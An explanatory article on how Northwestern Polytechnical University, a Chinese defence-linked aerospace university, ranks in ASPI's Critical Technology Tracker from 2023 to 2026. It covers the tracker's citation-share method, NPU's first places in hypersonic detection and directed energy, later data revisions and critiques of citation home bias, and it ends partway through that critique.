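# Northwestern Polytechnical University in ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker, 2023 to 2026

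## The university, the tracker and how a rank is computed

Northwestern Polytechnical University (NPU, or NWPU in some sources) is a public science and engineering university in Xi'an, Shaanxi province, China. It has about 28,000 students and specialises in aircraft, spacecraft and marine engineering. Since March 2023 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, has published the Critical Technology Tracker, a website that ranks countries and institutions by their share of the world's most cited research papers in dozens of technologies. NPU's rankings interest governments and foreign universities because the university trains engineers for China's arms industry, runs defence laboratories and has made drones for the Chinese military.

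### NPU's defence ties

NPU answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees China's defence industry. It took its present form in 1957, when an engineering institute merged with an aeronautics institute, and in 1970 it absorbed the aeronautical engineering department of a military academy in Harbin. According to *Northwestern Polytechnical University*, a profile by Monash University, an Australian partner, it is the only research university in China developing aeronautics, astronautics and marine engineering together.

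Seven universities under that ministry are known as the Seven Sons of National Defence: NPU, Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. The ASPI analyst Alex Joske (2019) argued in *China Defence Universities Tracker* that they are more accurately described as defence universities than as civilian ones. About half of their research spending goes to defence research (roughly 60% at Beihang), and all seven are accredited to work on top-secret weapons. More than 10,000 of their graduates go into the defence research sector each year, just under 30% of those who find jobs.

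The proportion was higher at NPU. Its profile in ASPI's *China Defence Universities Tracker*, the database that Joske's report introduced, gives it as 41.25% of the 2017 graduates who found work, the highest figure among the seven. Joske also mentions an NPU professor of automatic target recognition who sat on three expert advisory committees of the People's Liberation Army. Parts of two of the committees' names were blanked out in the professor's official biography.

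NPU has manufactured drones as well as researched them. It hosts a national defence laboratory for unmanned aerial vehicles, which received more than ¥420 million (A$87 million) between 2001 and Joske's report. According to the ASPI profile, no other Chinese university had a defence laboratory for drones. NPU's 365th Research Institute is also a company, Xi'an Aisheng Technology Group, which makes the ASN series of drones. When ASPI compiled the profile, Aisheng was a subsidiary of the university and the Chinese military was its largest customer. The company had once claimed to produce 90% of China's drones, but that figure is self-reported and undated, so it doesn't show the company's market share today.

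ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker is a separate project from the Critical Technology Tracker. It rates each institution as low, medium, high or very high risk, according to how close the institution is to China's military and security apparatus. The 2019 edition rated 92 institutions as very high risk, of which 20 were civilian universities and most of the rest were military units. NPU was one of the 92, as The Canberra Times' *ANU linked to very high risk Chinese universities* reported at the time.

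NPU's current rating is not public. ASPI has since revised ratings throughout the database, according to *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker*, an article on the institute's commentary site, The Strategist. ASPI now sells access to most entries, and NPU is not among the three institutions that remain free to view. One of those three is the Harbin Institute of Technology, which ASPI rates very high.

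### ASPI and the Critical Technology Tracker

ASPI was founded in 2001 and describes itself as independent and non-partisan. Its licence terms state that it is legally a Commonwealth company, meaning one that the Australian government controls. The first edition of the Critical Technology Tracker received funding from the US State Department's Global Engagement Center and from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit that works on technology and national security. *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023), the report that launched it, also acknowledges an earlier project that Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet funded in 2021, and material from the Australian government's Defence Science and Technology Group that helped with the database searches.

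The tracker is meant to give early warning. Research comes before products, so a country that starts to dominate the best-cited work in a field may later dominate the field itself. Gaida and colleagues give the example of China's nuclear-capable hypersonic missiles, which reportedly surprised US intelligence in August 2021. They argue that China's interest would have been easier to see if a tool like the tracker had been analysing publication data by early 2021. They make that claim with hindsight, but it explains why the tracker follows individual technologies and institutions instead of total scientific output. It covered 44 technologies at its launch in March 2023 and 74 by December 2025, according to ASPI's *Our Reports*.

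### Three categories that sound alike

A rank in the tracker always belongs to one technology. Three of the categories closest to NPU's work are easy to merge, and ASPI's *List of Technologies* (2025) defines them roughly as follows:

- *Drones, swarming and collaborative robots*: uncrewed vehicles or robots, in the air, on the ground, on the water or under it, that operate with limited human input or coordinate in self-organising swarms towards shared objectives. A single drone qualifies; it need not belong to a swarm.
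- *Autonomous systems operation technologies*: self-governing machines that perform tasks with limited human input. ASPI's examples include passenger and freight transport, uncrewed underwater vehicles and industrial robots.
- *Advanced robotics*: robots able to do complex tasks that people usually do, including robots that work with people or assemble themselves to suit a changing environment. The uses run from factories and hospitals to households and defence.

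The category descriptions overlap. An underwater drone fits the first two about equally well, and a collaborative robot could go under drones or advanced robotics, depending on whether it collaborates with other robots or with people. In practice, each category's search query determines which papers it includes. A first place in drones is therefore a different result from a first place in autonomous systems, even though a newspaper might use the terms interchangeably.

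These definitions date from November 2025. In 2023 ASPI used a slightly adapted version of the Australian government's 2022 list, so the definitions used for the earliest ranks may have been worded differently.

### From a search query to a rank

For each technology, ASPI's analysts write a search query and run it on the Web of Science Core Collection, a database of journal articles and conference papers that includes authors' addresses and citation counts. The first edition covered 2018 to 2022, and its queries returned 2.2 million papers, ranging from 871 for the smallest technology to 526,738 for the largest. The wording of a query matters because it can be too broad and include irrelevant papers, or too narrow and miss relevant ones. Gaida and colleagues chose not to publish the queries, to stop countries or institutions from gaming later editions, so nobody outside ASPI can rerun a ranking.

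Of the papers found, 98.7% were in English, so the count mostly excludes research in domestic Chinese journals. It also excludes all classified research, a significant omission for a university with top-secret accreditation.

ASPI then keeps only the high-impact papers, those among the 10% most cited in their technology for their year of publication. It compares papers within each year because a paper from 2018 has had four more years to collect citations than one from 2022. In the smallest technology, this leaves about 87 papers worldwide over five years. Other studies use the top 1%, but Gaida and colleagues rejected that threshold because some technologies had too few papers. It would have left about nine in the smallest.

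ASPI's case for using citations rests largely on patents. Patents cite 80% of the papers in the top 0.01% by citations, 60% of those in the top 0.1% and 40% of those in the top 1%, but almost none in the bottom half. These figures support the idea that highly cited research contributes to technology. However, they stop at the top 1%, while the tracker counts the top 10%, so the link is presumably weaker for many of the papers it includes.

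Then comes the division of credit. Each high-impact paper is worth one credit, however many people wrote it. ASPI's *Methodology* (2024) explains that a simple count of authors would favour large collaborations. The analysts split the credit equally among the authors, and split each author's part equally among the institutions that author lists. If a paper has *n* authors and one of them lists *k* institutions, each of those institutions receives from that author

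credit = 1 / (*n* × *k*).

An institution's high-impact share in a technology is then

share = 100 × (sum of the institution's credits) / (number of high-impact papers worldwide).

In an invented example, a paper has five authors, and each accounts for 1/5, or 20%, of the credit. The first lists both NPU and Beihang, so each university gets 10%. Two more authors list only NPU, one lists only Beihang, and the fifth works at an American university. NPU's total is 10 + 20 + 20 = 50%, or 0.5 of a credit. Beihang gets 0.3 and the American university 0.2, which brings the total to one credit. In the country ranking, China gets 0.8 and the United States 0.2.

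Suppose the technology has 200 high-impact papers in all. The analysts add up each institution's credits, divide each total by 200 and sort the results. The numbers in this table are also invented.

| Institution | Papers with at least one of its authors | Sum of credits | Share | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPU | 14 | 8.0 | 4.0% | 1 |
| Beihang | 17 | 7.0 | 3.5% | 2 |
| University C | 11 | 6.2 | 3.1% | 3 |
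| University D | 20 | 5.0 | 2.5% | 4 |

University D appears on the most papers but comes last of the four, because its researchers usually wrote them with many people from elsewhere. NPU comes first with 4% of the total. It leads Beihang by exactly one credit, or half a percentage point, so one more paper written entirely at Beihang would produce a tie. In the largest technology of 2023, half a percentage point would represent about 260 papers. A rank is therefore hard to interpret without the university's share and the size of the field.

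All this assumes that the analysts know which addresses belong to which institution, but authors write institutions' names inconsistently. ASPI's profile of NPU lists two abbreviations and three variant English names, such as "Northwest Polytechnic University". ASPI keeps a dictionary of such corrections, which had grown from about 400 entries to more than 2,000 by 2024, when ASPI also regrouped several institutions. A university loses credit when a variant of its name is missing from the dictionary. Ranks also depend on what counts as one institution. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is ranked as a single institution although it consists of 116 institutes, which Gaida and colleagues concede is an advantage no other organisation has.

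### The H-index, a second ranking

The tracker also ranks institutions by H-index, which is the largest number *h* such that *h* of an institution's papers have at least *h* citations each. If a university has six papers in a field, with 40, 22, 9, 5, 4 and 1 citations, its H-index is 4, because five papers have at least four citations but only four have at least five. A high H-index requires many well-cited papers, so raising the top paper from 40 citations to 4,000 would not change the university's H-index, and neither would adding fifty papers with one citation each.

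For the first edition, ASPI calculated the H-index over the same five years as the high-impact share, so that famous papers from decades ago could not raise the score of an institution that had since declined. ASPI also says it uses fractional credit for all its metrics, so its figure may differ from the H-index a citation database shows for the same university.

The two rankings can disagree. In natural language processing (software that handles human language), Microsoft ranked 6th by H-index in 2023 and 10th by high-impact papers. A statement that a university "ranks sixth" is therefore incomplete without the measure. As a rule of thumb, Gaida and colleagues consider the race between two countries too close to call if first and second place swap depending on the measure. Universities probably need at least as much care, because their shares are smaller and often closer together.

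### Technology monopoly risk

ASPI also gives each technology a traffic-light rating, which it calls technology monopoly risk. The rating depends on how many of the world's top ten institutions are in the leading country and on the ratio of that country's high-impact research output to the runner-up's. The default rating is low. A medium rating requires at least five of the ten institutions and at least twice the runner-up's output, and a high rating requires at least eight institutions and at least three times the output. A technology is therefore rated low if its leading country has 3.5 times the runner-up's output but only four of the top ten institutions.

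For example, the 2023 edition rated advanced aircraft engines, a category that includes hypersonic propulsion, as medium. China had 48.49% of the high-impact papers and the United States 11.69%, a lead of more than four times, which was well above the threshold for a high rating. But China had only seven of the top ten institutions, one fewer than a high rating required.

The rating describes a country's position in a technology, not a university's. NPU can affect it by adding credits to China's total and by taking a place in the top ten. If NPU rose from ninth to first at the expense of other Chinese universities, the rating would not change.

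## The first rankings in 2023

ASPI's first rankings covered papers from 2018 to 2022. NPU came first in two military fields: directed energy technologies, and the detection, tracking and characterisation of hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Beihang came first in drones, and the University of California system came first in both autonomous systems and advanced robotics.

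ASPI released these results in three stages. The March 2023 report that launched the tracker gave the leading countries' shares of high-impact papers in 44 technologies. In June, ASPI's *AUKUS Relevant Technologies* covered 23 technologies, seven of them new to the tracker, and named the leading institution in each. AUKUS is the partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed in September 2021, according to VOA (2023). It is best known for a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but a second part, Pillar 2, is for sharing advanced military technology. The Strategist's *AUKUS* (2023) acknowledged that the three governments had said little about which technologies Pillar 2 would include, so ASPI chose the 23 itself. In September, ASPI added 13 more technologies, in sensors and biotechnology.

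The June list is the most useful of these publications for tracing NPU because it includes a leader for every field. All the country shares and first places in the table below come from it. Six of the eight fields had already appeared in March with the same shares, allowing for rounding. Hypersonic detection and electronic warfare were new in June.

| Field | First place | NPU's rank | Best US institution | China's share | US share | Chinese institutions in top ten |
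|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones, swarming and collaborative robots | Beihang University | Not found | Not found | 36.1% | 10.3% | 5 |
| Autonomous systems operation technology | University of California system | Not found | University of California system (1st) | 26.2% | 21.0% | 3 |
| Advanced robotics | University of California system | Not found (3rd at best) | University of California system (1st) | 27.9% | 24.6% | 4 |
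| Hypersonic detection, tracking and characterisation | NPU | 1st | Not found | 73.3% | 14.1% | 9 |
| Directed energy technologies | NPU | 1st | Not found | 39.1% | 19.1% | 7 |
| AI algorithms and hardware accelerators | Tsinghua University | Not found | Not found | 36.6% | 13.3% | 7 |
| Advanced aircraft engines, including hypersonics | National University of Defense Technology | Not found | Not found | 48.5% | 11.7% | 7 |
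| Electronic warfare | National University of Defense Technology | Not found | Not found | 46.5% | 14.3% | 9 |

"Not found" means that ASPI's 2023 reports and articles, and the press coverage of them, give no figure. The rank itself could be high or low. NPU's percentage share is also missing, even in the two fields where it came first. In March, Gaida and colleagues charted the top 20 institutions for several AI, quantum and materials technologies, but for none of the eight in the table.

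Their text gives a little information about two of the gaps. The Chinese Academy of Sciences came second in advanced robotics, so NPU could have ranked no higher than third. In AI algorithms and hardware accelerators, the University of California was the highest or second-highest-ranked American university, but its overall rank is missing.

### Drones, autonomous systems and robotics

The drones category contained 1,052 high-impact papers. In the more precise figures from March, China had 36.07% of the credit, equivalent to about 380 papers, and the United States had 10.30%, equivalent to about 108. China's share was 3.5 times the American share, a large enough lead for a high technology monopoly risk rating. But that rating also required China to have eight of the top ten institutions, and it had five, so ASPI rated the risk for drones medium.

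Those five places suggest that Beihang and NPU had strong foreign competitors in drones, even though no other country produced a third as much high-impact research as China. ASPI's June list does not give Beihang's lead over the second institution. One percentage point in this field is about ten and a half papers, so a university could trail Beihang by only a few papers and still not be named.

China's lead was much narrower in autonomous systems operation technology, at 1.25 times the American share, and in advanced robotics, at 1.13 times. ASPI rated both low. The United States had four of the top ten institutions in autonomous systems, one more than China. Together, the three AUKUS countries overtook China in both fields, with 29.6% of the high-impact papers in autonomous systems and 33.0% in robotics. In drones, their combined share was 16.9%, less than half China's.

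The University of California's two first places in 2023 reflected the combined work of its ten campuses, including Berkeley and Los Angeles, which ASPI counted as a single institution (a later edition separated them). The Chinese Academy of Sciences, second in robotics, was an even larger group of institutes. NPU was therefore one university ranked against two groups of institutions, and the University of California's first places do not show whether NPU ranked above or below any individual campus.

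### NPU's two first places

Of the 23 fields in the June list, China held its largest share in hypersonic detection. Its 73.3% was 5.2 times the American share, while the third and fourth countries had 4.1% and 1.0%. China's lead over the United States and its nine institutions in the top ten easily earned the field a high rating. NPU therefore competed for first place mostly with other Chinese institutions.

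It is unclear how far ahead NPU was or how many papers its lead was based on. The June list contains no paper count for hypersonic detection, and The Strategist cautioned that samples were smaller for some emerging technologies. Advanced aircraft engines, the other hypersonics category, had 356 high-impact papers, so one percentage point there represented fewer than four papers. If hypersonic detection was about as small, a few well-cited papers from one laboratory could have decided who came first.

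NPU's first place was in detection, tracking and characterisation, which means finding a hypersonic object, following it and working out what it is. That does not make it the leader in research on hypersonic missiles. NPU also builds hypersonic vehicles. In 2022, as Zhang reported in the South China Morning Post, it announced a successful test flight of Feitian 1, a hypersonic aircraft that combined rocket and air-breathing engines and burned kerosene. Research on those engines would fit more naturally under advanced aircraft engines, where the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology came first. Research on detecting hypersonic vehicles probably overlaps somewhat with research on building them, since a designer also wants to know how visible a vehicle will be to radar.

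Foreign training played some part in China's lead. Of the researchers working in China who wrote highly cited papers on hypersonic detection, 19.5% had done postgraduate study in an AUKUS country, compared with 14.2% across the 23 fields. These percentages describe China as a whole, not NPU, and may be based on few people. ASPI derives them from career histories that researchers post online, and in advanced aircraft engines it had complete histories for only 85 researchers worldwide.

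NPU's other first place was in directed energy, which concentrates electromagnetic energy into a beam or pulse, as lasers and high-power microwaves do. The category had 1,378 high-impact papers, according to the March report. NPU's result was strong for a single university, given that the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a much larger organisation, ranked eighth.

China's national lead in directed energy was smaller than in hypersonic detection. China had seven of the top ten institutions and 2.05 times the American share, just above the minimum of two times for a medium rating. If six or seven papers' worth of credit had gone to the United States instead of to countries other than China, the rating would have fallen to low.

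Whether directed energy counts as a military field depends partly on how ASPI arranged its lists. In March ASPI listed it under energy and environment, next to biofuels and nuclear power. In June ASPI moved it under electronic warfare and kept the same country shares. The research plainly has military uses, but only the heading changed, so the category may well include civilian work.

NPU ranked first in two of the 23 fields. Only the University of California, with five, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with four, had more first places, and both are groups of institutions. The National University of Defense Technology, Harbin Engineering University and the University of Science and Technology of China also had two each, while Beihang and Tsinghua had one each. The comparison favours defence universities, because ASPI picked the 23 fields for their relevance to a military partnership.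 It also leaves out second and third places, where Beihang or Tsinghua might have done better than NPU.

ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, did not include NPU in its examples of Chinese defence universities that appeared regularly in the results. It named the National University of Defense Technology, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Harbin Engineering University.

The September update added no known first place for NPU. By then China led in 53 of 64 technologies and the United States in the other 11, according to Breaking Defense's *Aussie researchers warn Chinese ‘overwhelmingly’ ahead in sensor research* (2023). Of the ten sensor technologies in the update, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Wuhan University led seven between them, and Beihang led magnetic field sensors. Harbin Engineering University had ranked first in sonar in June, and if it kept that lead, NPU could have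 led at most one of the ten.

Beihang's result is also useful because it comes with percentages. The Maritime Executive's *China is Leading the World in Naval Sensing and Navigation R&D* (2023), which republished ASPI's analysis, gives Beihang 6.6% of the high-impact papers on magnetic field sensors, followed by the University of Nottingham with 2% and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 1.9%. Beihang's share was more than three times the runner-up's, clearly too large a lead to be a statistical accident. The June list names only the leader, so it doesn't show whether NPU's leads in hypersonic detection and directed energy were equally wide or far narrower.

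### ASPI's argument about military drones

In the March report, Gaida and colleagues used the country figures to assess China's prospects in drone warfare. They argued that swarms would matter more to armed forces than single drones because a swarm can pool its drones' sensor data. As an example, they cited Zhejiang University researchers, who had recently demonstrated a swarm that flew itself through complex surroundings and identified people using computer vision. ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker rated Zhejiang high risk, one level below the rating NPU received in 2019.

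They then looked at the technologies that a military swarm would need. China was far ahead in drones and electric batteries, but its lead in autonomous systems was narrow. Batteries determine how far a drone can fly and what equipment it can carry, and China had 65.4% of the high-impact papers on them, 5.5 times the American share.

The argument also covered defences against swarms, and by the tracker's figures China led in research on these as well as on making swarms. One defence is to destroy the drones' electronics with directed electromagnetic pulses, which fall under directed energy. Another is to trick the algorithms that control the swarm, so that the drones collide or attack a dummy target. Gaida and colleagues classed protection against such tricks as cybersecurity, where China led the United States by a ratio of 1.33 to 1.

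NPU does not appear in this drone example, although it has a drone laboratory and a drone company. Its link to the argument became clear only in June, when ASPI named it the leader in research on directed energy, a possible way of disabling drones. Beihang ranked first in the 2023 results for research on drones themselves.

The country figures support part of the argument well. Chinese researchers were publishing much highly cited work on nearly every component of a swarm, which would probably help a military drone programme. Two counts in the passage are lower than those in the report's own tables (eight of the top ten battery institutions instead of ten, and four in cybersecurity instead of five), so they understate China's position.

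The inference from research to military strength is weaker. ASPI's drones category does not distinguish civilian from military work, so a paper on surveying farmland can count as much as one on combat. The Zhejiang demonstration showed that one university could fly an autonomous swarm, but it would be harder for an army to use one against an opponent that jams signals and returns fire. Gaida and colleagues warned that turning good research into working technology is difficult. They gave the example of jet engines, where China had a large research lead but there were reports of reliability problems with the engines it manufactured.

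## The updates of 2024 to 2026

NPU's rank does not appear for any technology in the three updates ASPI has published since 2023, which contain more about its competitors. By August 2024, Chinese institutions held eight of the top ten places in drones and all ten in both aircraft engines and hypersonic detection, and no American institution remained in any of those three lists. ASPI also changed its search terms and regrouped some institutions in that update, so a university's rank could differ from 2023 even if its research had not changed.

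### Drones in August 2024

*ASPI's two-decade Critical Technology Tracker* (Wong Leung, Robin and Cave, 2024) moved the five-year window to 2019–2023 and extended the data back to 2003. In drones, the top five institutions were all Chinese. The only non-Chinese institutions in the top ten were Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology and Iran's Islamic Azad University, which came eighth. Beihang, first in 2023, may have kept its lead, and NPU may have been close behind, but the report's discussion of drones gives neither rank and does not name the top five.

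ASPI raised the technology monopoly risk for drones from medium to high because the number of Chinese institutions in the top ten rose from five to eight. That number depends partly on how ASPI groups institutions. The country shares hardly changed, with China's rising from 36.1% to 38.4% and the American share staying at 10.3%.

American institutions' share of high-impact drone papers fell from over 80% in 2003 to 10% in 2023. Chinese output rose steadily from 2003 to 2013, while output in the other leading countries stayed roughly level. After 2013 output rose in all of these countries, but fastest in China, whose cumulative total caught up with the American total in 2019.

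The early percentages come from very few papers. Wong Leung and colleagues counted between 13 and 296 high-impact drone papers a year. If the lowest count was for 2003 and the highest for 2023, American output rose from about 11 papers to about 30 while its share fell sharply. The small numbers also help to explain why the early rankings were unstable. Switzerland came second for 2003–2007 and 20th for 2019–2023, and the top five institutions of the earlier period were in Switzerland, Belgium, the United States and Turkey.

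Wong Leung and colleagues argue that China leads in drone production as well as drone research, since 90% of the commercial drones used in the United States are made in China. This figure supports their claim about China, but it is weak evidence about NPU, whose drone company sold mainly to the Chinese military.

### Aircraft engines and hypersonic detection

The 2024 report comes closest to giving NPU a rank in advanced aircraft engines. The National University of Defense Technology ranked first, and Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, one of the Seven Sons of National Defence, ranked second. The other three institutions in the top five also belonged to the Seven Sons, so NPU was one of six candidates for those places. Harbin Institute of Technology probably took one, because the report mentions that it ranks highly in this field. NPU's specialisation in aerospace makes third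 to fifth place plausible, but it could also have come sixth or lower.

The highest-ranked American university was the Purdue University System, in 20th place. For 2003–2007, the top two institutions had been NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

Wong Leung and colleagues interpret China's lead in engine research as an effort to catch up with countries that already make better engines. Patent data partly support this interpretation. China overtook the United States in high-impact engine research in 2011, but among patents still active, American applicants filed more each year until 2019 and had the larger cumulative total until 2021. China led on both patent measures by 2022. A Chinese university's high rank in this field could therefore reflect heavy investment in an area where China is weak.

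In hypersonic detection, where NPU came first in 2023, Chinese institutions held all ten of the top places in the 2024 report, up from nine in June 2023. NPU's new rank was not found. The field produced only 5 to 42 high-impact papers a year, according to the 2024 report. That is at most 210 papers over five years, so one percentage point represents about two papers at most. This makes it more likely that a few papers decided NPU's first place in 2023, although that edition used a different query.

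The table gives the August 2024 results for the eight fields covered in the 2023 table. The ratings follow from ASPI's rule.

| Field | China's share | US share | Chinese institutions in top ten, 2023 edition | Chinese institutions in top ten, 2024 edition | Monopoly risk in 2024 | NPU's rank in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones, swarming and collaborative robots | 38.4% | 10.3% | 5 | 8 | High | Not found |
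| Autonomous systems operation technology | 34.3% | 18.4% | 3 | 7 | Low | Not found |
| Advanced robotics | 34.5% | 19.7% | 4 | 7 | Low | Not found (2nd at best) |
| Hypersonic detection and tracking | 72.9% | 13.2% | 9 | 10 | High | Not found |
| Directed energy technologies | 43.7% | 16.4% | 7 | 7 | Medium | Not found |
| AI algorithms and hardware accelerators | 30.9% | 14.0% | 7 | 6 | Medium | Not found |
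| Advanced aircraft engines | 63.1% | 7.0% | 7 | 10 | High | Not found (3rd at best) |
| Electronic warfare | 51.5% | 12.3% | 9 | 10 | High | Not found |

The three AUKUS countries together were ahead of China in both autonomous systems and robotics in 2023, but had fallen behind in both by the 2024 edition.

### New search terms

ASPI rewrote its queries for the 2024 edition so that they would work across 21 years of papers. One difficulty is ambiguous words such as "microsatellites", which engineers use for small satellites and geneticists use for repeating sections of DNA. A careless search would count cancer research papers under a space technology.

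Aircraft engines show how much the new data could matter. China's share rose from 48.5% in the 2023 edition to 63.1% in the 2024 edition. Yet the two editions have four of their five years in common, because the newer one drops 2018 and adds 2023. Wong Leung and colleagues put China's share for 2023 alone at around 70%. Suppose that every year had the same number of papers and that the data had not otherwise changed. Let *x* be China's share in 2018 and *S* the sum of its four yearly shares from 2019 to 2022. Then

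(*x* + *S*) / 5 = 48.5

(*S* + 70) / 5 = 63.1.

The second equation gives *S* = 245.5, and the first then gives *x* = −3. A share can't be negative, so newer papers alone don't explain the rise, even allowing for steady growth in the field. The revised query probably found a different, larger set of papers, since the busiest year in the 2024 data has 191 high-impact papers, more than half of what the first edition counted in five years.

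By the same calculation, China's share in drones would have had to rise by only about 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2023, which is believable. The rise would have had to be about 33 points in robotics and 40 in autonomous systems. Those increases are possible but steep, so the new queries probably contributed in those two fields too.

### Regrouped institutions

ASPI also corrected many more institutions' names. Its analysts matched addresses against the Research Organization Registry, an international list of research bodies, and filled gaps by hand, partly from ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker. The corrections may have restored credit that NPU lost in 2023 because papers used variants of its name. ASPI has not published how the corrections affected individual universities.

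According to its methodology page, ASPI now counts the University of California system's campuses separately. This was the biggest change for comparisons with the United States. ASPI also separated the Indian Institutes of Technology, but it merged several American health institutes into one. It made these changes to identify the institution that actually does the research, and it acknowledges that this required some judgement.

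Splitting a rival institution into separate entries can raise NPU's rank even if NPU publishes nothing new. In this invented example, a technology has 400 high-impact papers, and each institution not shown has fewer than five credits.

| Institution | Credits | Share | Rank before the split | Rank after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of California system | 20 | 5.0% | 1 | No longer ranked |
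| Beihang | 14 | 3.5% | 2 | 1 |
| NPU | 10 | 2.5% | 3 | 2 |
| Berkeley | 9 | 2.25% | Part of the system | 3 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.5% | Part of the system | 4 |
| San Diego | 5 | 1.25% | Part of the system | 5 |

NPU moves from third to second and passes its American rival, although its share is still 2.5%, the Californian researchers still have 20 credits between them, and the United States' national share is unchanged. The split could also drop NPU to fourth if Berkeley and Los Angeles had 11 credits each, because both would then rank above it.

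Something similar may have happened in advanced robotics. In 2023 the University of California system ranked first and the Chinese Academy of Sciences second. After ASPI split up the California system, the Academy ranked first, according to The Strategist. New papers and search terms may have contributed, but removing the only institution above the Academy could have been enough. ASPI still ranked the Academy and the Purdue University System as single institutions, so it did not split up every group.

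### Which comparisons are safe

Comparisons within one edition are the safest. For example, ASPI used the same query and groupings for all 21 years in its history of drone research from 2003 to 2023. The early years still need caution, because Wong Leung and colleagues warn that, twenty years ago, a single high-impact paper in a new field could make the difference between ranking 20th and second.

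Large national leads are broadly comparable between the 2023 and 2024 editions. For example, China had about 73% of the high-impact papers in hypersonic detection in both. Small differences in national share are much less reliable, and so are increases in the number of Chinese institutions in a top ten.

A comparison of NPU's rank across those editions would be even weaker. If NPU rose past the University of California, the split alone might explain it. Comparing NPU with Beihang or Tsinghua is fairer, because ASPI lists no regroupings involving either university, but new search terms or corrected names could still have reversed a close result. An analyst with the data could check whether NPU's credits and share rose along with its rank, preferably after recalculating both periods with the same queries.

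Wong Leung and colleagues also caution that chance affects institutions' results more than countries', because each institution has fewer papers. For institutions, they recommend using cumulative totals rather than annual figures. Those totals are steadier but favour universities that were strong many years ago.

### The updates of December 2025 and 2026

ASPI published its next update on 1 December 2025, covering papers from 2020 to 2024, and another in 2026, covering 2021 to 2025. In its December article, ASPI had promised more updates for early 2026, but the exact publication date of the 2026 update was not found. No later update was found.

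| Edition | Years of papers | Technologies | Technologies led by China | Technologies rated high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2018–2022 | 64 | 52 | 14 |
| August 2024 | 2019–2023 | 64 | 57 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 2020–2024 | 74 | 66 | 33 |
| 2026 | 2021–2025 | 74 | 69 | 41 |

The 2023 figures are the ones Wong Leung and colleagues give for the previous edition. Breaking Defense reported at the time that China led in 53 technologies, not 52.

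The number of technologies in which China led rose from 57 to 66 in December 2025, mostly because ASPI had added ten technologies to the tracker and China led eight of them. Its total among the 64 older technologies rose by only one. Four of the additions also received a high rating, which accounts for almost half of the increase in high ratings from 24 to 33. The list stayed at 74 technologies for the next increase, which came from China overtaking the United States in natural language processing, genetic engineering, and nuclear medicine and radiotherapy.

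ASPI's article on the December 2025 update does not name NPU. Tsinghua led five technologies, the most of any university, so NPU cannot have led more than five. The Chinese Academy of Sciences led 31. NPU's two first places in 2023 came from a different edition and a list of only 23 technologies, so they don't show whether its position has improved.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the strongest American institution, ranked in the top ten in ten technologies in December 2025 and in eight in 2026. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, the strongest institution outside China in both updates, rose from 14 top-ten rankings to 17. No corresponding count was found for NPU, so it cannot be compared with MIT on this measure.

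ASPI's article on the 2026 update does not name NPU either, but it reports that two of the fields closest to the university's work, advanced robotics and autonomous systems operation technology, moved from medium to high monopoly risk. Chinese institutions must therefore hold at least eight of the top ten places in each field, leaving at most two for American institutions. In 2023, American institutions held four places in autonomous systems.

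In August 2024 China's output was 1.8 times the American figure in robotics and 1.9 times in autonomous systems, both too low even for a medium rating. By 2026 it was at least three times the runner-up's in both fields, even though the two editions share three of their five years of data. Either the gap widened very quickly in 2024 and 2025, or changes to the data contributed. ASPI did what it called a full refresh of the dataset for the December 2025 update, but its article does not break down the effect by technology. China's lead in both fields now appears large, but it is less certain how much of the increase comes from new research.

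### Access to the current rankings

NPU's current ranks are difficult to check because ASPI sells access to the institution tables. The tracker's page for advanced robotics has two such tables, one ranking institutions by share of highly cited papers and the other by H-index, but non-members can see only the headings. Charts of institutions' performance in robotics since 2005 are also restricted to members.

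ASPI's paid membership includes institution rankings, talent flows, more than 20 years of historical data and access to all 74 technologies (ASPI, 2025). The articles on the last two updates are free, but they focus on countries and a few leading institutions.

ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker might fill most of the gaps for August 2024. Its new entry for the Chinese Academy of Sciences gives the Academy's global and national ranks in 64 technologies. NPU's entry is not free to view, and it is unknown whether it contains a similar list.

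## What critics say the ranking cannot show

The only later rank ASPI has released for NPU outside its paid tables is first place in hypersonic detection, in Wong Leung and colleagues' totals for the 21 years from 2003 to 2023. They do not give the university's rank for 2019–2023. Hypersonic detection produced 398 high-impact papers worldwide over the 21 years, too few for ASPI to say in which year China overtook the United States. In directed energy, where NPU also came first in 2023, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology leads the 21-year totals. Beihang leads them in drones and MIT in autonomous systems.

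The main objections to the tracker are about what such ranks mean, and ASPI's analysts concede several of them.

### Citations from home

A high citation count doesn't always mean that other scientists found a paper useful, because researchers also cite their own papers and tend to favour papers from their own country. Gaida and colleagues acknowledge both habits but say that self-citation can be legitimate. They leave out citations from several national databases, including a Chinese one, to limit the effect of domestic citations in weaker journals. Wong Leung and colleagues add that scientists in a small field may be more likely to cite people they have worked with or met at conferences.

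Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2024), in *Paper Tiger?*, measured how far countries favour their own research. They took 3.75 million articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 leading English-language journals, covering 20 fields, and traced 202 million citations to them. A large country cites itself often simply because it has many scientists. The benchmark therefore assumes that each country supplies citations in proportion to its share of the world's papers, and home bias is the excess:

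home bias = (home share of the citations a country receives) − (its share of the world's papers).

Chinese papers received 57.2% of their citations from China. That is 42.3 percentage points above the implied benchmark of 14.9%, and this excess is China's home bias. American papers received 37.1% of their citations from the US, which had a home bias of 15.9 points. China had the largest home bias of any country in 18 of the 20 fields. China's home bias was 28.5 points for papers published in 2000 and has grown since.

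Qiu and colleagues then scaled each country's home citations down to the benchmark. Their correction simplifies to

adjusted citations = total citations × (1 − home bias).

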